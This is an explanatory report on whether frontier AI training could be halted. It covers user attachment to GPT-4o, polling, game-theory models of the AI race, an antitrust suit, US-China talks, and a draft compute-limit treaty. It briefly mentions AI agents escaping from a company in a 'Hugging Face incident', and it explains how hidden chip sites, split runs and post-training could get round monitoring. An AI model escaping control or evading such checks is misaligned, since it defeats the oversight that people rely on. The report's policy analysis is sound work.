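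The scores may not measure what people missed. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so users remembered the occasional very moving one, but they did not test this on users. The first author's company sells the scoring tool, and no human experts checked its scores. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5, and they used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, its service for software developers. Wu notes that OpenAI never kept a fixed copy of the last ChatGPT version of GPT-4o in the API. The protesters may therefore have been attached to a somewhat different model from the one tested.

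Still, the test casts doubt on whether higher scores alone would have won these users over. Someone who values a particular model's manner, or their history with it, does not get that back from a model with better scores.

### Attachment mainly protects old models

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, during the first protest. More than 90% of them were from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Only six posts in all were mainly about performance. Naito concludes that once many people are attached to a model, changing or removing it for safety reasons becomes politically and commercially difficult, so regulators have only a limited time to act.

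Naito did not measure attitudes to regulation. The posters were reacting to a company's decision about its product, and some might have accepted the same change if a government had shown that the old model was dangerous. OpenAI also eventually retired GPT-4o despite the attachment, which counts against the strongest version of the claim. But Naito is probably right that withdrawing a popular model is harder than never releasing it. GPT-4o had loyal defenders even though its replies may have missed signs of a crisis more often.

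Users' attachment affects when a halt should begin, because each release adds another model that some people will refuse to give up. A government that waited until models were too dangerous to leave in use would have to take them away, and would face much more resistance than if it had stopped their training.

Attachment may even weaken a company's reason to train new models, since loyal customers are more likely to keep paying for an existing model if no better one appears. OpenAI's response to the protesters shows a limit to this effect. The company used their feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more appealing, and within six months most ChatGPT use had moved to GPT-5.2. But there is no sign that OpenAI trained these models because the protesters wanted successors.

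### Customers who want the next model

Programmers and businesses are a better example of users who want the new models that a halt would prevent. Many of them use OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many companies, so a customer can switch with little effort. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three model releases there and found that use of each new model jumped at once, then levelled off within a few weeks.

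New models have not always replaced old ones. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, customers mostly switched to it from the previous version. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon had more use than the other models it was compared with, but demand for those models did not fall at the same time. It seems to have created uses that nobody had paid for before. A halt would prevent that kind of growth, and the people who would have benefited might never realize it.

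But many customers on the same marketplace care more about price than about getting the best model. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled only 23%, although their total use was still growing. The two shares do not cover exactly the same models, but the fall is so large that many developers must have been choosing open models for new work.

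A halt at the frontier would leave this cheaper supply in place, and developers of open models could keep improving their models up to the limit set by the halt. A halt would change little for a customer who wants last year's abilities at a tenth of the price.

A lot of software keeps using an old open model after a better one comes out. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured requests to open-weight models that outside companies run for their customers. Among the main models in the sample, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 received 32% of requests, while their successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, received about 25%. These are shares of requests, not spending, and the 32% combines two older models.

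Large organisations have reasons to switch models slowly. A company that has tested a model on its own documents may have to rewrite its instructions and repeat the tests before it can switch. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and university customers can turn some older models back on for a limited period while they adapt. Like the #keep4o protesters, these customers want more time with the models they already use.

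People who use chatbots directly seem freer to switch. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found that 170 active users used an average of 2.8 services, and only 17.6% used just one. The sample is small, and people can use several services without abandoning any of them. But among the 45 people who used Claude, those who used more services tended to be less satisfied with it, so some may still have been looking for something better.

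Easy switching would matter less if a halt covered every developer. Programmers often need the best model because their competitors have it, and that pressure would largely disappear if nobody could offer a better one. They would still miss out on any work that only a more capable model could do.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys of the general public, at least in the United States, show the opposite of impatience for more capable models, which suggests that most users aren't impatient for them either.

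Some pollsters have asked directly about a pause, including Verasight, in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, and the Future of Life Institute (2025). Others have asked only about the speed of AI development, including Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC, in a poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). A Fox News poll, reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), made voters choose between caution and keeping ahead of countries like China.

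| Poll | People asked | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until there are stronger regulations? | 67% for, 16% against, 17% unsure |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | US adults | Pause advanced AI immediately until developers prove it safe? | Just under two-thirds for |
| Fox News, reported by Balara, December 2025 | Registered US voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead? | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
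| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% unsure |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too quickly, about 25% about right, 8% too slowly |

The AP-NORC poll found that majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought development was too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure from another poll that month, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

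Two polls suggest more support for slowing or regulating AI development than for an open-ended halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a June poll, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, and to no regulation by 78% to 14%.

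The wording of the pause questions also makes it easy to say yes. Verasight asked about a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, which is a higher bar than the next version of ChatGPT. It told people that some experts had proposed the idea but did not mention lost growth, medical advances or competition with China. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both campaign for stronger controls on AI, so their results also call for some caution. But the Fox News question mentioned competition, and most voters still preferred to be careful.

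Polls also give mild and strong preferences equal weight. In a Verasight survey that ended on 4 August 2025, two-thirds of Americans favoured a pause, about half of them strongly. OpenAI released GPT-5 three days later. The users who wanted GPT-4o back were a much smaller group, but they had subscriptions they could cancel, and OpenAI restored the model by the weekend.

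## Why does no company or country want to stop first?

A company whose staff and chief executive want AI to slow down still has a reason to keep training models, because its rivals might not stop. In the summer of 2026, Axios found that AI companies increasingly agreed that progress might need to slow, but none thought it could risk slowing down alone. Governments have much the same worry about each other. Researchers describe the problem with two simple games, only one of which allows a shared halt to last.

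### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two countries each choose between halting frontier training and racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice for each country whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both halted than if both raced. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with country A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B halts | B races |
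|---|---|---|
| A halts | 6, 6 | 1, 10 |
| A races | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B halts, A gets 6 by halting and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by halting and 4 by racing. A therefore races either way, B does the same, and they end up with 4 each instead of 6. Signing an agreement to halt would not help unless something forced them to keep it, since each would gain 4 by breaking it while the other kept it.

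Now suppose that racing could cause a catastrophe that harms both countries equally. If one country racing creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe that costs each side 100, both have an expected loss of 5, including the one that halted. Suppose the expected loss rises to 7 if both race. Subtracting these losses changes the table:

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 6, 6 | −4, 5 |
| A races | 5, −4 | −3, −3 |

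If B halts, A now does better by halting (6) than by racing (5), and the same is true for B, so neither has a reason to break a shared halt. This happens whenever the expected loss from one country racing is more than 4, the amount a country would otherwise gain by breaking the halt.

But if B races, A does better by racing (−3) than by halting (−4), so mutual racing is also stable. Halting alone would be better for A only if the second racer added more than 3 to the expected loss. Game theorists call a game with these two stable outcomes a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Some papers on AI call it a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

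In a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to halt. With these numbers, A gains one point by halting if B halts and loses one if B races, so A should halt if it thinks B probably will. If falling behind were ten points worse, A would still gain one point by halting if B halts, but would lose 11 if B races, so it would have to be about 92% sure that B will halt. Fear of coming second can therefore make a halt nearly as hard to reach as in a prisoner's dilemma, though it can't turn a stag hunt into one.

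Two governments can also have different incentives if they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. If the United States puts the expected loss from one racer at 5 and China puts it at 2, the United States would keep to a shared halt but China would gain by breaking it, so convincing only one government of the danger is not enough.

### A dilemma or a problem of trust?

Several researchers have tried to work out how large the danger must be before a shared halt becomes stable. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives the simplest answer. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. A shared halt is then stable when the chance of catastrophe is above

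W / (W + D)

where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a catastrophe would be. If they are equal, the chance has to be above 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post's author notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so an agreement could be stable even by the estimates of people who are racing. One reader replied that leaders might value winning more than this suggests, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

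*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), compares careful development with faster development that neglects safety. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do in the economy and the military. Suppose the country that builds it first gets 10 points, the other gets 2, and a country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of being first from a half to three-quarters. Accelerating is then worth a quarter of the 8-point difference, or 2 points. If the shared harm from rushing is below 2 points, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, careful development by both is stable. Acceleration by both is stable in either case, because one country's rush is enough to cause the full harm to everyone.

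Countries choose more than once whether to race, so each can threaten to resume racing if the other cheats, but this threat works only until AGI arrives. In the RAND model, the final prize has nine times as much weight in a decision to cheat when AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next round as when it has a 10% chance. Unless the harm countries fear already outweighs the advantage of being first, an agreement gets harder to keep as AGI seems nearer. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) includes risks that accumulate over the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

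Real rivals are rarely equal, so *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one side be ahead. It assumes that a racer who wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In one case, the winner gets everything and both sides have a fairly clear idea of what it takes to win. If the two are level, the paper's formulas imply that a shared pause is stable once each side thinks catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Either side would pause while the other raced only if it thought catastrophe was at least 8.9 times as bad. If the loser still got 30% of the benefits, the threshold for a stable shared pause would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

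A large lead makes the leader more willing to stop and the laggard less willing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. The leader would then pause even if the laggard raced, provided catastrophe were more than about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard would keep to a shared pause only if catastrophe were more than 3.6 times as bad, because racing while the leader paused would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between those two figures, the leader stops and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

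Roussel and colleagues believe governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend has not been steady. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

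Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. A country urgently needs to win only if superintelligence would give the winner decisive military superiority. But in that case, a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres before the system was finished. AI would also have to improve extremely fast to give one country such a lead, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could seize power at home.

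Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with payoffs for two states. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. But Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing looks safer. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, but a 20% chance of an equally bad outcome if it leaves development to China. A government concerned only with national survival would build it.

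Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the models can't show which game the United States and China are playing. They do show that anyone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma assumes the feared loss is small compared with the prize.

### When rivals know too much about each other

Developers who refuse to stop can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and picks a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

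The table applies their formulas to teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability ranges from 0 to 2, so the strongest possible team could take full precautions and still beat a weak team that took none.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
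| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, two teams that know nothing about either team's capability take full precautions, because cutting them would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the risk. When both teams' capabilities are public, a leader that is only slightly ahead has to cut its precautions to keep the other team from overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3, it can take precautions of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

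Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and capability affects who wins much more than risk-taking does. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams.

AI companies publish test scores and sell their models to anyone who wants to compare them, so they know a lot about how they compare with their rivals. In this model of the race, that knowledge makes them take more risks. But rivals in a halt need to know whether the others have stopped, which an inspector could confirm without revealing how good a company's best model is.

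Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by merging teams, sharing technology and building trust. These are hard for companies to do, partly because competition law limits cooperation between rivals.

### A lead of a few months

Bostrom puts any lead among the leading companies at a few months, so a company that stopped training for six could easily lose its place. Gan estimates that a leader six months ahead could pause for 12 months before a rival caught up. That is probably too long for these companies, because the rival in Gan's scenario initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do a great deal of original research, so their progress would slow less if one of the others stopped.

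Companies are also closer to being in a prisoner's dilemma than countries are, because a company would pay for only part of the damage from a catastrophe. Executives have a personal reason to fear the worst outcomes, which would kill them too, but the company would still pay for only part of the damage from a smaller disaster.

The heads of the companies disagree about coordinating a slowdown. Altman says pacing will be worth its downsides and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), though he also says progress will remain rapid. OpenAI supports working with other frontier developers whether or not the government helps, and wants international rules on when development should slow or stop. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

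Companies have an advantage over countries because a government can order them all to stop. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favour of closing off the path to superintelligence, argues that peacefully ending a race between companies would require a national government to intervene, while ending one between countries would require unprecedented international coordination. In the first table, a fine of more than 4 for racing would make halting the better choice for each company.

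### When a joint slowdown may be illegal

Without such an order, companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, which restricts deals between rivals that leave customers worse off. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide pacing, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

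The plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal deal that would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the coordination began earlier, and cite as evidence the July letter in which employees described the pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs in an antitrust lawsuit against four AI companies object to private agreements between rivals, but many companies say they need such an agreement before they can slow down. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

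Amodei had already written that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies, or at least enabled them. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", which suggests that the companies want to protect their position from newer competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

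That suspicion is reasonable. A halt for everyone could save the leading companies a lot of money, and an antitrust exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown might also cover agreements that mainly kept prices high. But the companies may not need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from an ordinary deal not to compete. Until a court or regulator settles this, a cautious lawyer would probably tell a company not to promise its rivals anything.

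### "We will stop if you do"

Campaigners have asked the heads of AI companies to promise publicly that they will stop if all the others do. This is easier to promise than stopping alone, because no company has to go first.

A promise to halt could be enough in a stag hunt, because each company already prefers a shared halt and only needs to believe that the others will join. It would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would gain by breaking its promise once the others had stopped. For the promise to hold, a company would have to lose more by breaking it than the 4 points it gains by racing in the first table.

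Katzke and Futerman consider a public statement a fairly weak commitment, because whoever breaks it mainly loses credibility. They doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state that thought its survival was at stake. A company usually has less at stake, so a contract or a law with large penalties could bind it.

The word "all" also gives every developer a veto. If Altman and Amodei promised to stop once every frontier developer did, Zuckerberg could keep the promise from ever taking effect by refusing to join. A company that expected this could make the promise at no risk to itself, so others would learn little from it about what the company would do. A promise would be more informative if it named the rivals that had to stop and the party that would confirm they had.

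Exchanging detailed promises would also be legally riskier. The subscribers' lawsuit treats public statements made on the same day as part of an illegal agreement, and detailed promises would look much more like one. Companies could reduce this risk by promising to support a law that stopped everyone at once. Anthropic's position is already close to this, since it will slow down only if the whole industry does and has asked governments to help make that happen.

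### Could the United States stop before China?

American opponents of a halt usually name China as the rival that would take the lead. Trump has said that slowing down would let China catch up, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. After the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues note that the institute cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

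China trails the United States in AI, but perhaps not by much. The best open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are about four months behind the best closed models. The gap in computing power may matter more in a halt, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and a country with fewer chips needs longer to catch up. In Gan's scenario, a follower with fewer chips would take 12 months to close a six-month gap, while one with as much computing power as the leader would take 4.4. Deterring the better-equipped follower from secretly breaking an agreement would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American officials who cite the chip advantage as a reason to race could also cite it as a reason to negotiate now, while China would gain only slowly from a breach.

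Chinese developers also learn from American ones. They can read published research and train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. If most of their progress came from copying, a halt in the United States would slow China too. The 81% in Gan's scenario comes from fitting a mathematical model to forecasters' judgements about how fast a follower would catch up, so it doesn't establish how much China depends on copying.

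Open-weight models make a halt harder to enforce, because developers in countries outside an agreement can build on them. A deal between the United States and China would have to limit what companies may publish as well as what they may train.

In September 2026, the Chinese government described American calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had proposed cooperation but, in the same essay, warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Chinese officials could easily see his plan as an attempt to slow the race while America was ahead.

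### What China might want from a halt

China would clearly gain if the United States stopped alone. It might also gain from a shared halt, which would keep the United States from pulling further ahead and give Chinese chipmakers time to improve. If China expected to lose the race, a shared halt would be better for it than continuing.

But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that is behind also has the most to gain from cheating. American officials can fear this without believing that Chinese leaders are reckless, as long as they believe those leaders don't weigh the harm from a catastrophe heavily enough to give up a better chance of winning.

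Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping took a more measured tone than Trump during his September visit to Washington, saying that AI must develop under human control. The LessWrong post on the AI race notes that he had also mentioned the risk of losing control in a recent speech. Speeches are easy to make, and a government can fear losing control of AI while still hoping to build it first. But these statements still fit a stag hunt better than they fit a China that sees no danger.

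During that visit, the two governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to improve crisis communication between their armed forces. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps could help stop problems from escalating.

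A hotline could help both governments reach a similar view of the danger, though it can't show whether the other side has stopped training. If agents like those in the Hugging Face incident escaped from a Chinese company, American officials would learn from a quick warning that China faces the same problem. The warning might also keep them from mistaking an accident for an attack.

A real halt would need much more, and even then might not last. Gan calculates how long two rival countries would be willing to pay for the monitoring that keeps both from cheating. In an example that fixes the leader's time to respond at 12 months, the agreement holds for about 19 months, until growing stocks of chips leave too little time to respond to a secret breach. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. At the original cost,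 the agreement would last about 25 months if both countries also did matching safety research that each could verify. Racing is also a stable outcome, so the two countries could keep racing even when an agreement would leave both better off.

### The White House's position

In mid-September 2026, Trump said that "very negative forces" were behind the growing opposition to AI and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. But less than two weeks later, his government agreed to discuss the risks of AI with China, although Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* notes.

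The US president has been clear that he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. His view of the risk from AI seems less settled, since he has dismissed the danger while letting his government open talks about it. He could still accept a halt that China joined if he trusted the inspections, but he would be very unlikely to order American companies to stop first.

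## How would a ceiling on training runs work, and what would wear it down?

Neither the United States nor China would stop without proof that the other had stopped, so a halt needs a limit that inspectors can check. Most proposals limit the computation, measured in FLOP, that anyone may use to train a model. The most detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles.

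### Why limit computation?

MIRI's team would rather limit what models can do, but that would mean testing each one after training, and a dangerous model would be hard to contain. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that a developer has deleted every copy. (Peter Barnett helped draft the treaty, and is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 pause debate.)

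Computation is easier to limit beforehand, because a large run needs thousands of expensive chips that inspectors can count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that safety tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a limit on computation works even if nobody knows what will go wrong.

Few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. A supply chain would be very hard to build in secret, although China is openly developing its own.

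### What the treaty would ban

The draft treaty sorts training runs by size. The last column shows how long each would take on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it first and may monitor it | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
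| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned | More than 73 days |

An H100 chip running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 10²² in a week. Those 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. They would need 40 years to match GPT-4's training run and 1,000 years to match Grok 4's.

The ceiling is only a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and by mid-2025 companies had already trained 50 to 100 models above it. MIRI's team set it this low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same compute. People could keep using existing models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so the treaty sets a separate, lower limit on post-training.

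A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to use only methods from an approved list and show inspectors all its code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and they could stop it if the model showed worrying abilities. Many university departments could afford the 16 chips needed to reach the lower limit in a week, so foreign inspectors would have to approve a good deal of ordinary academic work. The supervising body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

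### Finding and watching the chips

Countries that joined would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it at a site open to inspection. They would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would need approval to move them.

MIRI's team expects a site with 100,000 chips to be easy to find because of its size and electricity use, and thinks the same is probably true of one with 10,000. The team is unsure about 1,000 chips, and thinks fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. This gap is serious because a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and one with 100 could do it in four months. To find small sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers,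 who could claim asylum abroad under the treaty.

Inspectors would also check what the declared chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also require slower cables between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions, so slow connections would hinder training while existing services kept running. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

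Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The treaty's governing council could also cap how many chips manufacturers made each year, which would reduce the overhang.

### Limits on research

A ceiling on computation does not stop researchers from finding ways to train more capable models with less computation. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still build specialised systems, such as those for drug discovery or medical diagnosis.

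To enforce a ban on some AI research, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI's team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. But the ban would cover doing, teaching and publishing forbidden research, and around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The team cites as a precedent a 1946 US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it. American courts have never settled whether that law violates freedom of speech. The objection to surveillance is strongest here because governments would be watching people as well as data centres.

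### Who would enforce the treaty?

The United States and China would be the first members of a governing council, which could add others. A technical body under the council would run inspections and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The council decides by consensus, even on whether to inspect a suspected secret site, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. To compensate, both countries would run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learned. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal what was inside the building. Once the council approved an inspection, the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

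Members could not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the treaty without special permission. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. MIRI's team compares this to the sanctions, cyberattack and airstrikes that other countries have used against Iran's nuclear programme. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

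These threats are believable against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons. If either pulled out, it would be unlikely to hand over its chips.

### Could the chips enforce the limit?

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom is from the campaign group PauseAI, rely more on the hardware itself. In their simplest scheme, each chip would be licensed to perform a set number of operations. After that, it would stop or slow down until its owner got a new licence from a regulator. This would work without an internet connection. Manufacturers could add the feature to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a skilled attacker might forge licences.

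A stronger version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that counts the operations behind each piece of a model and passes on a digital receipt. The receipts would add up to a total for the whole model, and the chips would stop when that total reached the limit. This would need several years of research. MIRI's team thinks reliable monitoring inside chips is two to five years away, so its proposed treaty would start with on-site inspectors.

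To enforce a ceiling on training runs, a regulator would have to know which chips were working on the same model. If it only counted operations on each chip separately, a developer could split a large run among many chips and stay within the limit for each.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want an expert panel to lower the limit as methods improve. The panel would give new models a broad set of tests and lower the limit if a model reached a given score with less computation than earlier models had needed. MIRI's team would lower the limit too, but would also try to stop the methods from improving.

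### Do more capable models always use more computation?

The figure below for GPT-4 comes from the reported size and length of its training run, and the figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI. The others are estimates cited in MIRI's draft.

| Model | Year of release | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of the treaty's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
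| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| gpt-oss-120B (an open-weight OpenAI model) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |

More capable models have not always taken more computation to train. DeepSeek-V3 used about a seventh as much as GPT-4, yet MIRI's team described it as near the state of the art in August 2025. GPT-5 also used less than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. More computation usually helps when developers use the same methods, but a newer model with better methods can outperform one trained with more computation. To keep abilities where they are, a ceiling therefore has to be well below the largest existing run and keep falling.

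### How fast do better methods lower the bar?

Suppose that a given level of ability takes C FLOP to reach today, and that methods improve by a factor of g each year. After t years, it takes

C / gᵗ

MIRI's team used an estimate of 3 for g. Peter Barnett also cites more recent estimates, and together they range from 3 to 60. The table shows how long the computation needed would take to fall to various levels.

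| Fall in the computation needed | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| From Grok 4's run to the treaty's ceiling | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| From Grok 4's run to a week on 16 H100s | 9.8 years | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |

A developer could reach Grok 4's level within the treaty's ceiling in early 2027 at the fastest estimated rate, or in 2031 at the slowest. These estimates are too far apart to tell whether a fixed ceiling would be useful for years or only for months.

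Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress at the slowest rate. A treaty could tighten its limits gradually as methods improved, but there might be little warning of such a jump.

The limit on undeclared chips would have to shrink too. If methods improved threefold a year, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, even one H100 would exceed it. Governments would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI's team thinks would be wrong even if it were possible.

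But these rates come from a period when companies were spending billions of dollars to find better methods. Progress would probably be slower under a treaty that banned much of that research and all of the largest experiments.

### Getting round a limit on training

Post-training is the easiest part of the treaty to break secretly. Someone with 16 H100s could download an open model and exceed the post-training limit in less than three months, without having enough chips to be required to declare them. The limit is strict enough to matter. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason, and estimates of the two models' training compute differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimates are rounded, but R1 would have broken the limit unless rounding explains nearly all of the difference. But if post-training methods also improve threefold a year, the same gain would take less than 10²³ FLOP by early 2027.

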